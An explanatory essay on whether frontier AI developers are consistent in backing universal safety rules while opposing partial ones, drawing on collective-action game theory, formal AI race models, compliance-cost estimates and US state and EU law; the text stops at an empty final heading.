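# Why AI developers back rules that bind everyone and oppose rules that bind only some

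## The argument and what it claims

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta in the United States. Several say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They have opposed some laws requiring them to guard against such outcomes and asked legislators for others. One defence of this record comes from the theory of collective action, which deals with cases where everyone gains if all hold back but anyone who holds back alone loses. According to this defence, a worried developer should oppose a partial rule (a binding rule that leaves some serious competitors unbound) and support a universal rule (one that covers every serious competitor, whatever its home country).

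OpenAI has opposed a rule that would bind only some developers and supported rules that would bind all of them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) to oppose a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols against chemical, biological and nuclear harms, with the state's attorney general among the enforcers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and compatible international standards, including standards on when development should slow or stop.

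Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and proposed principles for AI laws. Stanton (2026) counted five in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its own safety policy to avoid promising unilaterally the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

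More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs gave the reason in July 2026, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the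 other does, though both would do better if both cooperated.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Restraint costs competitive position. A developer that takes a costly safety step, by choice or because a law compels it, loses ground to rivals that do not.
2. Unbound and less careful rivals take up the position it loses. Climate economists call this leakage; the general word here is displacement, the movement of an activity and its risk from a restrained actor to unrestrained ones.
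3. A partial rule therefore costs the bound firm without lowering total risk.
4. A universal rule avoids this, because no serious rival remains free to take up the lost position.

So a firm that sincerely fears catastrophe opposes the partial rule and supports the universal one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, contains the fullest company statement of this reasoning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2026 version withdraws Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without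 strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

The policy accordingly has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The columns differ most for systems that could automate the work of large research teams. For these, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even users backed by top-tier states could not cause catastrophic harm by misusing a model or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company column lists ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of internal development and published risk reports, with the caveat that Anthropic cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. Anthropic also notes that developers inside a credible industry-wide regime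 would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This bears on premise 4, because a universal rule could then reduce the burden of safety as well as share it.

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the passage is a forecast. It concerns unilateral restraint, a sacrifice that one actor makes with no assurance that rivals will match it, whereas a law binds several firms at once. The reasoning applies to a partial rule only to the extent that the rule leaves out rivals that matter, and a law that covered the four companies named above would already solve the problem among those four. Wiener's office used this point to argue for state legislation. In a press release on the California State Senate website, it promised that SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, would create a "level playing field" for developers that had so far made only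 voluntary commitments.

### How much premise 3 needs

Premise 3 is a strong claim, and a little arithmetic shows how strong. Suppose the bound firm does an amount of work *a*, and each unit carries risk *r*. A partial rule cuts that risk by *d* per unit. An amount of work *s* then moves to unbound rivals, whose work carries risk *q* per unit. Total risk changes by

*s*(*q* − *r*) − *d*(*a* − *s*).

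The first term is the harm from displacement, and the second is the gain from making the firm's remaining work safer. With the invented values *a* = 40, *r* = 1, *d* = 0.2 and *q* = 1.5, total risk falls by 1 if 10 units of work move to rivals and rises by 0.4 if 12 move. Rivals' work in this example is 1.5 times as risky as the firm's was before the rule, and the break-even point comes when a little over a quarter of the firm's work has moved to them.

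Premise 2 therefore requires unbound rivals to be less careful than the bound firm was before the rule. If they are exactly as careful (*q* = *r*), the rule lowers total risk unless all of the work moves. Partial displacement also gives a worried developer no good reason to oppose the rule. If half the safety gain is lost, half remains, and the natural response would be to accept the rule and press for a wider one.

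The formula is crude, and in places it understates the argument. It leaves out the safety research that Anthropic expects a restrained developer to lose. It also adds risks together, but the chance of a catastrophe may depend mostly on the most reckless developer. In that case, restraint by the others would achieve little even if no work moved, so premise 3 could be true even if premise 2 were false.

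Critics of the July statement attacked different parts of the argument. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes the bluntest reply, from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection fails if premises 1 and 2 are true, because a company that stopped alone would hand the work to someone else. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the US labs paced themselves, in effect saying that an American slowdown would still be partial. Others saw incumbents raising costs for newcomers. The Next Web presents this as an allegation, not a proven motive, but it is a reason not to treat support for a universal rule as proof of worry.

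A further difficulty with the step from the premises to a firm's conduct is that two different kinds of firm can state the four premises and lobby against the same bills, so long as nobody offers a universal rule. A conditional cooperator will accept restraint if and only if it is assured that others accept it too, while an unconditional opponent prefers no binding rule even to one that binds everybody.

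### Three kinds of partial rule

The word "partial" covers three situations, and the rivals left unbound are different in each.

When a single state such as California or New York passes a rule, the fear is that work will move elsewhere in the United States. Kwon warned in the 2024 letter that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and quoted a member of Congress who expected companies to incorporate in other jurisdictions or withhold their models from the state. How many American rivals escape such a law depends on its drafting. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and the location of the company's headquarters does not by itself determine whether the law applies.

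A single-country rule binds anyone who develops or sells models in one nation or bloc, including foreign firms. The European Union's AI Act is one example, and a US federal statute could be another. Such a rule does not bind developers that stay out of that market.

A domestic-only rule constrains a country's own developers but not their foreign rivals, either because it does not cover them or because the authorities cannot enforce it against them. In the American debate, those rivals are nearly always Chinese. Axios reported a fear among US labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap.

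Confusing these situations makes the argument look stronger than it is. A federal statute would close the gap that a single-state rule leaves between American companies, but by itself it would not bind a developer in China with no American business. A company that opposes a California bill by pointing to Chinese competition, and asks for a federal law instead, has not given a collective-action reason for preferring the federal law. There may be such a reason, because Washington, unlike Sacramento, can negotiate with Beijing. Lehane came close to giving it in 2026 when he wrote that the United States needs credible standards at home if it is to lead internationally. But that is an argument for a national rule as a step towards a universal one, and it accepts that a partial rule can be worth having.

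### The objections that come bundled with it

Companies rarely make the argument about unbound rivals on its own. They usually add three other objections: that differing state laws are costly to comply with (the patchwork objection), that states lack the expertise, and that a bill's particular duties are bad. These arguments are easily mixed in a single sentence. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter from OpenAI to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025) wrote that companies in China are "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". The first quotation is about unbound rivals, but the phrase "inconsistent standards" raises the patchwork objection. When OpenAI (2025) summarised the letter on its website the next day, it kept that phrase and called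 the regulations themselves "patchwork".

Inconsistent state laws and Chinese rivals that aren't bound by similar rules are separate problems, because either could be solved without solving the other. If Congress replaced every state law with a single national rule, the inconsistency would end, but Chinese companies would be no more bound than before. If China adopted and enforced equivalent rules while American states kept passing different ones, Chinese companies would be bound, but the inconsistency would remain.

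Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gave the patchwork objection in nearly pure form at a panel in December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that he pointed to online-safety laws that demand age verification while restricting the personal data companies would need to do it. He also worried about clashing definitions of AI products and the cost to small businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate of about $600 billion in federal savings through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. None of these arguments depends on whether a rival is careless. A weak national standard, or no rules anywhere, would satisfy the patchwork objection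 as well as a strong standard would, but would not satisfy a firm whose complaint was that its rivals are free to be reckless.

The objection about expertise concerns who should regulate. Kwon wrote in 2024 that federal agencies have the technical depth and security knowledge to handle weapons risks, and that states competing for the same scarce specialists would dilute that expertise. Lehane repeated the point to Newsom, and proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would change who checks a developer's work, but it would not bind any more of its rivals. The objection does not always lead to opposition. In 2026 Lehane still preferred federal assessment of models, for much the same reasons, but endorsed a California bill on independent assessors.

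Some developers object to a bill's duties themselves, and wider coverage does not meet that objection. A developer that thinks an audit requirement is useless will still think so if its competitors have to comply, so it should want the bill amended. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". On Wiener's reading, Kwon's case rested on the risk of a patchwork of state laws, on expertise and on competitiveness. Kwon did mention China, as a reason for a clear federal framework that would keep America's lead. But he did not write anywhere in the letter that less careful developers would take up the work a Californian law held back, which is the claim premise 2 requires.

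### The law as of December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour reporting window. According to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act is law, with a code of practice for developers of frontier models, though according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Brussels has agreed to weaken its requirements. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments, and the leading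 House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being rewritten. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the rewrite would let the bill override only state laws weaker than itself.

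## When it is rational to refuse to act alone

The case for refusing to act alone applies a theory from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it. If a benefit reaches everyone in a group whether or not they contributed, each member does better by letting others provide it. A large group will therefore usually fail to provide the benefit unless someone compels members to contribute or gives contributors a reward that others do not get. Small groups have better prospects, partly because one member may gain enough from the benefit to provide it alone. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so on Olson's theory they are more likely to cooperate than an industry of thousands would be.

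Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied a case in which people openly wanted someone to compel them. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a Newsweek report on professional ice hockey, published after the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. Most players still didn't wear helmets. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One player said it was foolish to go without a helmet and that he did so because the others did, but added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them."

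According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots, though Schelling's article does not report a vote. The column argues that the rules people support may reveal more about what they value than their individual choices do. A frontier developer could defend itself with the same argument and ask the public to judge it by the laws it supports. But a company announces its support for regulation in front of legislators, customers and employees, and the announcement by itself binds nobody, whereas a secret ballot has no audience and its result may bind the voter.

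### Two games with the same lobbying position

Two games show how a firm can sincerely want a rule that binds every firm but oppose one that binds only itself. In each game, two firms choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists Firm A's first.

Illustration 1: a prisoner's dilemma

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
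| Firm A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Illustration 2: an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Firm A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Firm A does better by racing whatever Firm B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. In the assurance game, each firm prefers to do what the other does. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone.

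Suppose both firms are racing and a legislator proposes a rule. A rule on both raises A's payoff from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 1 to 4 in the assurance game. A rule on A alone, with B still racing, lowers it from 1 to 0 in either game. So in both games A supports a rule on both firms and opposes a rule on itself alone, and it can hold both positions sincerely.

A promise from B can change A's choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that B will restrain. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from racing. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2*p* + 1, or when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 1 from racing, so A would break its own pledge even if it were certain that B would keep one. A firm in that position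 needs a law whose expected penalty for cheating is greater than the 1 it gains by cheating.

The assurance player's case against a rule on itself alone is weaker than it looks, because it depends on B continuing to race. B has the same payoffs as A, so if B sees that the law holds A to restraint, B does best by restraining too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would certainly race. Let *q* be the chance that B responds with restraint. A's expected payoff under the partial rule is then 4*q*, against 1 if both firms would otherwise race, so A should accept the rule once *q* exceeds one quarter. This threshold is lower than one half because A no longer gives up the 3 it could have had by racing against a restrained rival. A firm in this game that opposes a rule on itself alone must think its rival is unlikely to follow.

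Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the general form of the calculation while working at OpenAI. Write *a* for a firm's payoff when both restrain, *b* when it restrains alone, *c* when it races against a restrained rival, and *d* when both race. Restraint pays if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each letter corresponds to one of their five factors that make cooperation easier: more trust that the other firm will cooperate, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. The payoffs matter as much as the trust. In Illustration 2, any one of these changes lowers the required trust from one half to one third: raising *a* from 4 to 5, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5, cutting *c* from 3 to 2, or cutting *d*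 from 1 to 0.5.

Laws, liability and customers can all change these payoffs. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in an established industry bear more of the cost of their own failures. Some features of AI make such a race more likely. When two developers are nearly level, either can lose the lead by slowing down slightly. And when some companies take the risks less seriously than others, the cautious ones have less reason to expect others to match their caution.

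Askell and colleagues treat restraint as a deliberate yes-or-no choice that the other side can see. They acknowledged that real companies may neglect safety unintentionally, and that when an agreement is vague, it may be unclear whether a company has broken it. They also thought that modeling the choice as a game played only once was too pessimistic, because companies meet repeatedly and can build trust early and punish a breach later.

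### The firm that wants no rule at all

An unconditional opponent, by contrast, would rather have no rule than one that binds everyone. Its payoff might be 1 if both firms show restraint, 0 if it alone does, 4 if it races while its rival shows restraint, and 2 if both race. A universal rule would then lower its payoff from 2 to 1. It may think the danger is small, or expect to lose more revenue than safety is worth to it.

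| Type of firm | A rule on both firms | A rule on itself alone | A credible promise by the rival, with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's-dilemma player | Supports | Opposes | Races anyway |
| Assurance player | Supports | Opposes, unless the rival is likely enough to follow | Restrains |
| Unconditional opponent | Opposes | Opposes | Races anyway |

Players in a prisoner's dilemma and players in an assurance game will both accept a rule that binds everyone to cooperate. If they can only promise each other to cooperate, only players in an assurance game will keep the promise, provided they expect the others to keep it too.

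The column for a rule on both firms would separate the opponent from the other two if companies always spoke frankly, but an opponent facing a bill that binds it alone may gain by saying that it would welcome a rule for everyone. Suppose that saying this, instead of saying that it wants no regulation, raises the chance of defeating the bill by *v* and the chance of a universal rule by *u*. Defeating the bill leaves the firm better off by 2 and a universal rule leaves it worse off by 1, so the firm gains from the statement whenever 2*v* is greater than *u*. If *v* is 5 percentage points and *u* is a tenth of a point, the expected gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.001.

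Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk. When a universal rule is unlikely whatever the company says, *u* is close to zero, and an opponent of the rule can make the same statement as a conditional cooperator without hurting its own interests. The statement can hurt the opponent only when a universal rule has a real chance of passing, so observable tests of sincerity have to draw on those cases.

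### How many have to join

With two firms, the only alternative to acting alone is for both to act. With more, some can hold back together while others carry on. Schelling's analysis of such cases centered on *k*, the smallest number of firms that would be better off holding back together, while the rest carry on, than if no firm held back. If *k* equals the whole group, only a complete agreement is worth joining. If *k* is smaller, an incomplete agreement with at least *k* members benefits them, although the free riders outside it do better still. A developer that will accept only a universal rule is in effect claiming that *k* is large enough to require every serious competitor.

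Whether it is rational to refuse to act alone depends on the problem, as Schelling's examples show. Whalers who limit their catch achieve nothing if enough others hunt without limit, so their success depends on how many stay outside the agreement. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, and they lose nothing when others use the light without paying. AI safety includes both kinds of problem. Preventing a catastrophe that any one careless laboratory could cause is like limiting the catch. Safety research that every laboratory can use is more like the lighthouse, because a group of developers could fund it without waiting for the rest.

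In an assurance game with many players, once enough of them restrain themselves, restraint becomes the better choice for everyone else, and the others join without compulsion. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, however, Schelling showed that when a large group restrains itself, outsiders may benefit so much from that restraint that they have no reason to form an agreement of their own.

The mere existence of a coalition can also change the payoffs. Schelling observed that a player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing one that his league requires. Likewise, a developer that slows down by choice may look weak to investors and recruits, while one that slows down to obey a law does not. But joint restraint is not necessarily good for the public. Schelling pointed out that conspirators organising a monopoly also face a collective-action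 problem, and Askell and colleagues noted that customers benefit when firms fail to cooperate to avoid a price war. So a developer can sincerely want a rule that binds both itself and its rivals, even if the public should refuse that rule.

### Which game the developers are in

The fear of slowing down alone fits both payoff tables, so it is not enough to support Axios's comparison of the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would also prefer to race when it knew that its rivals had slowed down.

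Scholars who apply these games to states disagree about which one fits. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They reasoned that if the technology would give one state a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) has payoffs in the same order as Illustration 2, with 5 for each side if neither races, 3 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that states face a prisoner's dilemma with no third party to enforce cooperation. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous it is to win. If the winner would probably lose control of its own system, racing against a restrained rival is unattractive.

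A laboratory game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) makes this dependence on danger precise. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company that chose unsafe development may lose everything it has earned, and the more often it did so, the greater the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected payoffs for companies that always make the same choice, where *R* is the chance that an always-unsafe company loses everything. Two safe companies earn 59 each, and two unsafe ones earn 68(1 − *R*) each. When a safe company meets an unsafe one, the safe company earns 5.4 and the unsafe one earns 121.6(1 − *R*).

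| Chance of ruin, *R* | What follows for the two companies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Both prefer joint racing to joint restraint, and would oppose even a universal rule |
| 0.13 to 0.515 | A prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | An assurance game |
| Above 0.921 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

The paper reports boundaries at 0.515 and 0.921, and its payoffs imply another at 0.13. The same company can be any of the three types, depending on how dangerous it believes its work is. If it rates the danger high, it should find a universal rule easy to accept, and if it rates the danger very high, it should restrain itself even without one.

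In this game, ruin strikes only the company that took the risk, which is plainly wrong for catastrophes. If either company's failure destroyed both, and their chances of failure were independent, the boundaries at 0.515 and 0.921 would not change, but the range in which both companies prefer joint racing would shrink to values below about 0.07. Sharing the danger therefore gives companies more reason to want a common rule, but no more reason to restrain themselves alone.

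Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed and watch each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the maximum speed of development. Once the leading firm's capability passes what that knowledge can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may end up doing either, as in an assurance game. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but even progress close to the maximum speed of development does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

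In their model, ordinary profit-seeking can also lead firms to oppose even a rule that binds everyone. In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant once capability has passed the safety threshold, pacing together is more profitable than racing together only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*m*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed, and *m* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If *m* is 20% a year and *g* is one half, pacing is more profitable only when the hazard is above 10% a year. At 5% a year, both firms would prefer no rule. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that firms that cared about others' losses would find it easier to pace.

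### What the race models imply for a rule on one developer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

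When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving *e* lowers these figures to zero and 60%. A developer that regards a Chinese victory as no better than a catastrophe therefore has the strongest reason to cut corners on safety, and so do its rivals if they feel the same way about losing.

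Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and stays at two thirds if the teams also learn each other's. Fudenberg and Koh concluded nearly the opposite, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival can respond. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to take more risk. Firms in the 2026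 model can react, so seeing a rival's progress lets them deter it from cheating. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but their model can easily accommodate one. Suppose there are two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and a law requires full safety of one. If the free team chooses safety *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so it maximises *s*(1 − *s*²/2) by choosing about 0.82, compared with 0.5 without the law. It chooses more safety because it no longer has to give up as much to win. The same method also works for three teams, one of them bound.

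| Teams and enmity | Safety of each free team, without and with the law | Chance of disaster | Bound team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50, 0.82 | 50%, 12% | 0.25, 0.33 |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 0.33, 0.48 | 67%, 50% | 0.11, 0.04 |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0.67, 0.85 | 33%, 12% | 0.44, 0.54 |

The partial rule lowers the chance of disaster in all three cases. It leaves the bound team worse off only with three teams and full enmity, because the two unbound rivals still compete with each other and the bound team gets nothing from their success. With less enmity, the bound team is better off, because it values a safe outcome even when another team wins. A developer that feared catastrophe more than defeat would probably feel the same way.

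The two-team case also shows why such a developer might still refuse to move first. If it adopted full safety and its rival stayed at 0.5, its payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.13. It gains only if the rival sees the commitment, believes it and adjusts. A law is easier to see and harder to withdraw than a company's own policy, so a partial rule is more likely than a voluntary commitment to make the rival adjust.

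These results depend on the strong assumptions that all the teams are alike, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race has a finishing line. Askell and colleagues called the case for a finishing line speculative. They noted that AI development may instead be an endless race to stay ahead, and that being first may bring little advantage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, even though shared safety testing or an agreement to spread exceptional profits could favour cooperation.

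*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one laboratory's restraint with a common rule. Three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, safety and research that makes models more capable. Each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the paper's main example, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals partly slow down, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

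This supports the developers' preference for a universal rule, but not the claim that partial restraint achieves nothing. Gan's results also suggest that the content of a universal rule matters. In his model, requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. He applied the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

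Gan's figures are an illustration, not a forecast. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would choose that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes the model fit. The benefit of delay depends on safety research making steady progress in the extra months. If it made none, slowing down could increase the danger by prolonging exposure to risky systems.

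The laboratories in his model are also equally careful, and so are the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* when they know nothing about capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two symmetric players who learn about safety at the same rate. These models can therefore explain why developers race, but they cannot test whether restraint moves the risk to less careful rivals.

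Most of this work also assumes that rules are enforced. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rule on both firms changes nothing if regulators rarely catch cheats, because each firm still gains 1 by racing. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models regulators as players alongside users and developers, so regulators may choose not to enforce the rules. In earlier work that *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) summarises, developers built safe systems only when users based their trust on how effective the regulators were. A player in an assurance game needs less policing, because it wants to restrain itself as long as it believes its rival will do the same. But a rule gives it little reason for that belief if nobody expects the regulator to enforce it.

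## Whether restraint moves the risk to less careful rivals

Premise 1 (restraint costs a developer ground) and premise 2 (less careful rivals take that ground) are both claims about amounts. Consider a firm whose activity is 1 and whose risk per unit of activity is also 1. A safety duty cuts its risk per unit by *s* and costs it an amount of activity *x*. Rivals take up a share *d* of the lost activity, and their work carries risk *k* per unit. (These letters replace the ones in the earlier formula.) The duty lowers total risk if

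(1 − *x*)(1 − *s*) + *dxk* < 1.

The first term is the risk from the work the firm still does, and the second is the risk from the work rivals do in its place. Suppose that rivals take up all the work the firm loses (*d* = 1) and that their work is twice as risky (*k* = 2). A duty that makes the firm's work 30% safer but reduces its activity by a tenth lowers total risk from 1 to 0.83. A duty that makes its work only 5% safer and reduces its activity by a fifth raises total risk to 1.16. A developer who objects that a bill would raise total risk by moving work to rivals can therefore be right about some clauses and wrong about others.

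Rearranging the inequality gives the safety gain that a duty has to exceed:

*s* > *x*(*dk* − 1)/(1 − *x*).

| Activity lost, *x* | Gain needed if *dk* = 2 | Gain needed if *dk* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

If *dk* is 1 or less, any safety gain lowers total risk. For example, rivals who are twice as risky but take up only half of the lost work do no net harm.

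### What safety duties cost

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. It puts the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities, at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. That is about a thousandth of the cost of a training run in the tens of billions of dollars. People working at AI labs thought the figure was nearer 1% after counting complexity, staff and delay, and the blog guesses that outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American lead in compute, the computing power used to build and run models, to about 9.8-fold.

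These estimates are a blogger's guesses rather than figures from a regulator or a company, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, a 2% increase in cost sets a developer back by three to six days. The blogger is more worried about laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the blog describes as requiring yearly impact assessments from schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI to make decisions. Those costs fall on thousands of users who may give up on the technology, and nobody can express them as a share of the cost of a training run.

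Delaying a model sets a developer back far more than paperwork does. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him on the Mythos model, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The same blog quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they put in a prospectus, but this warning doesn't specify how large the slowdown could be.

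A mandatory waiting period would set developers back by an amount in between. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Any fixed delay also sacrifices more progress as the field speeds up. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. At that rate, a six-week delay sacrifices as much progress as a three-month delay would have the year before.

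Premise 1 is therefore true of long delays and close to false of the transparency laws now in force. But the length of a delay doesn't determine *x* by itself. A developer that postpones a release loses sales while its researchers keep working on the next model. If it postpones training, it also falls behind in capability. The size of either loss depends on how close the nearest rival is.

### Who could take up the work

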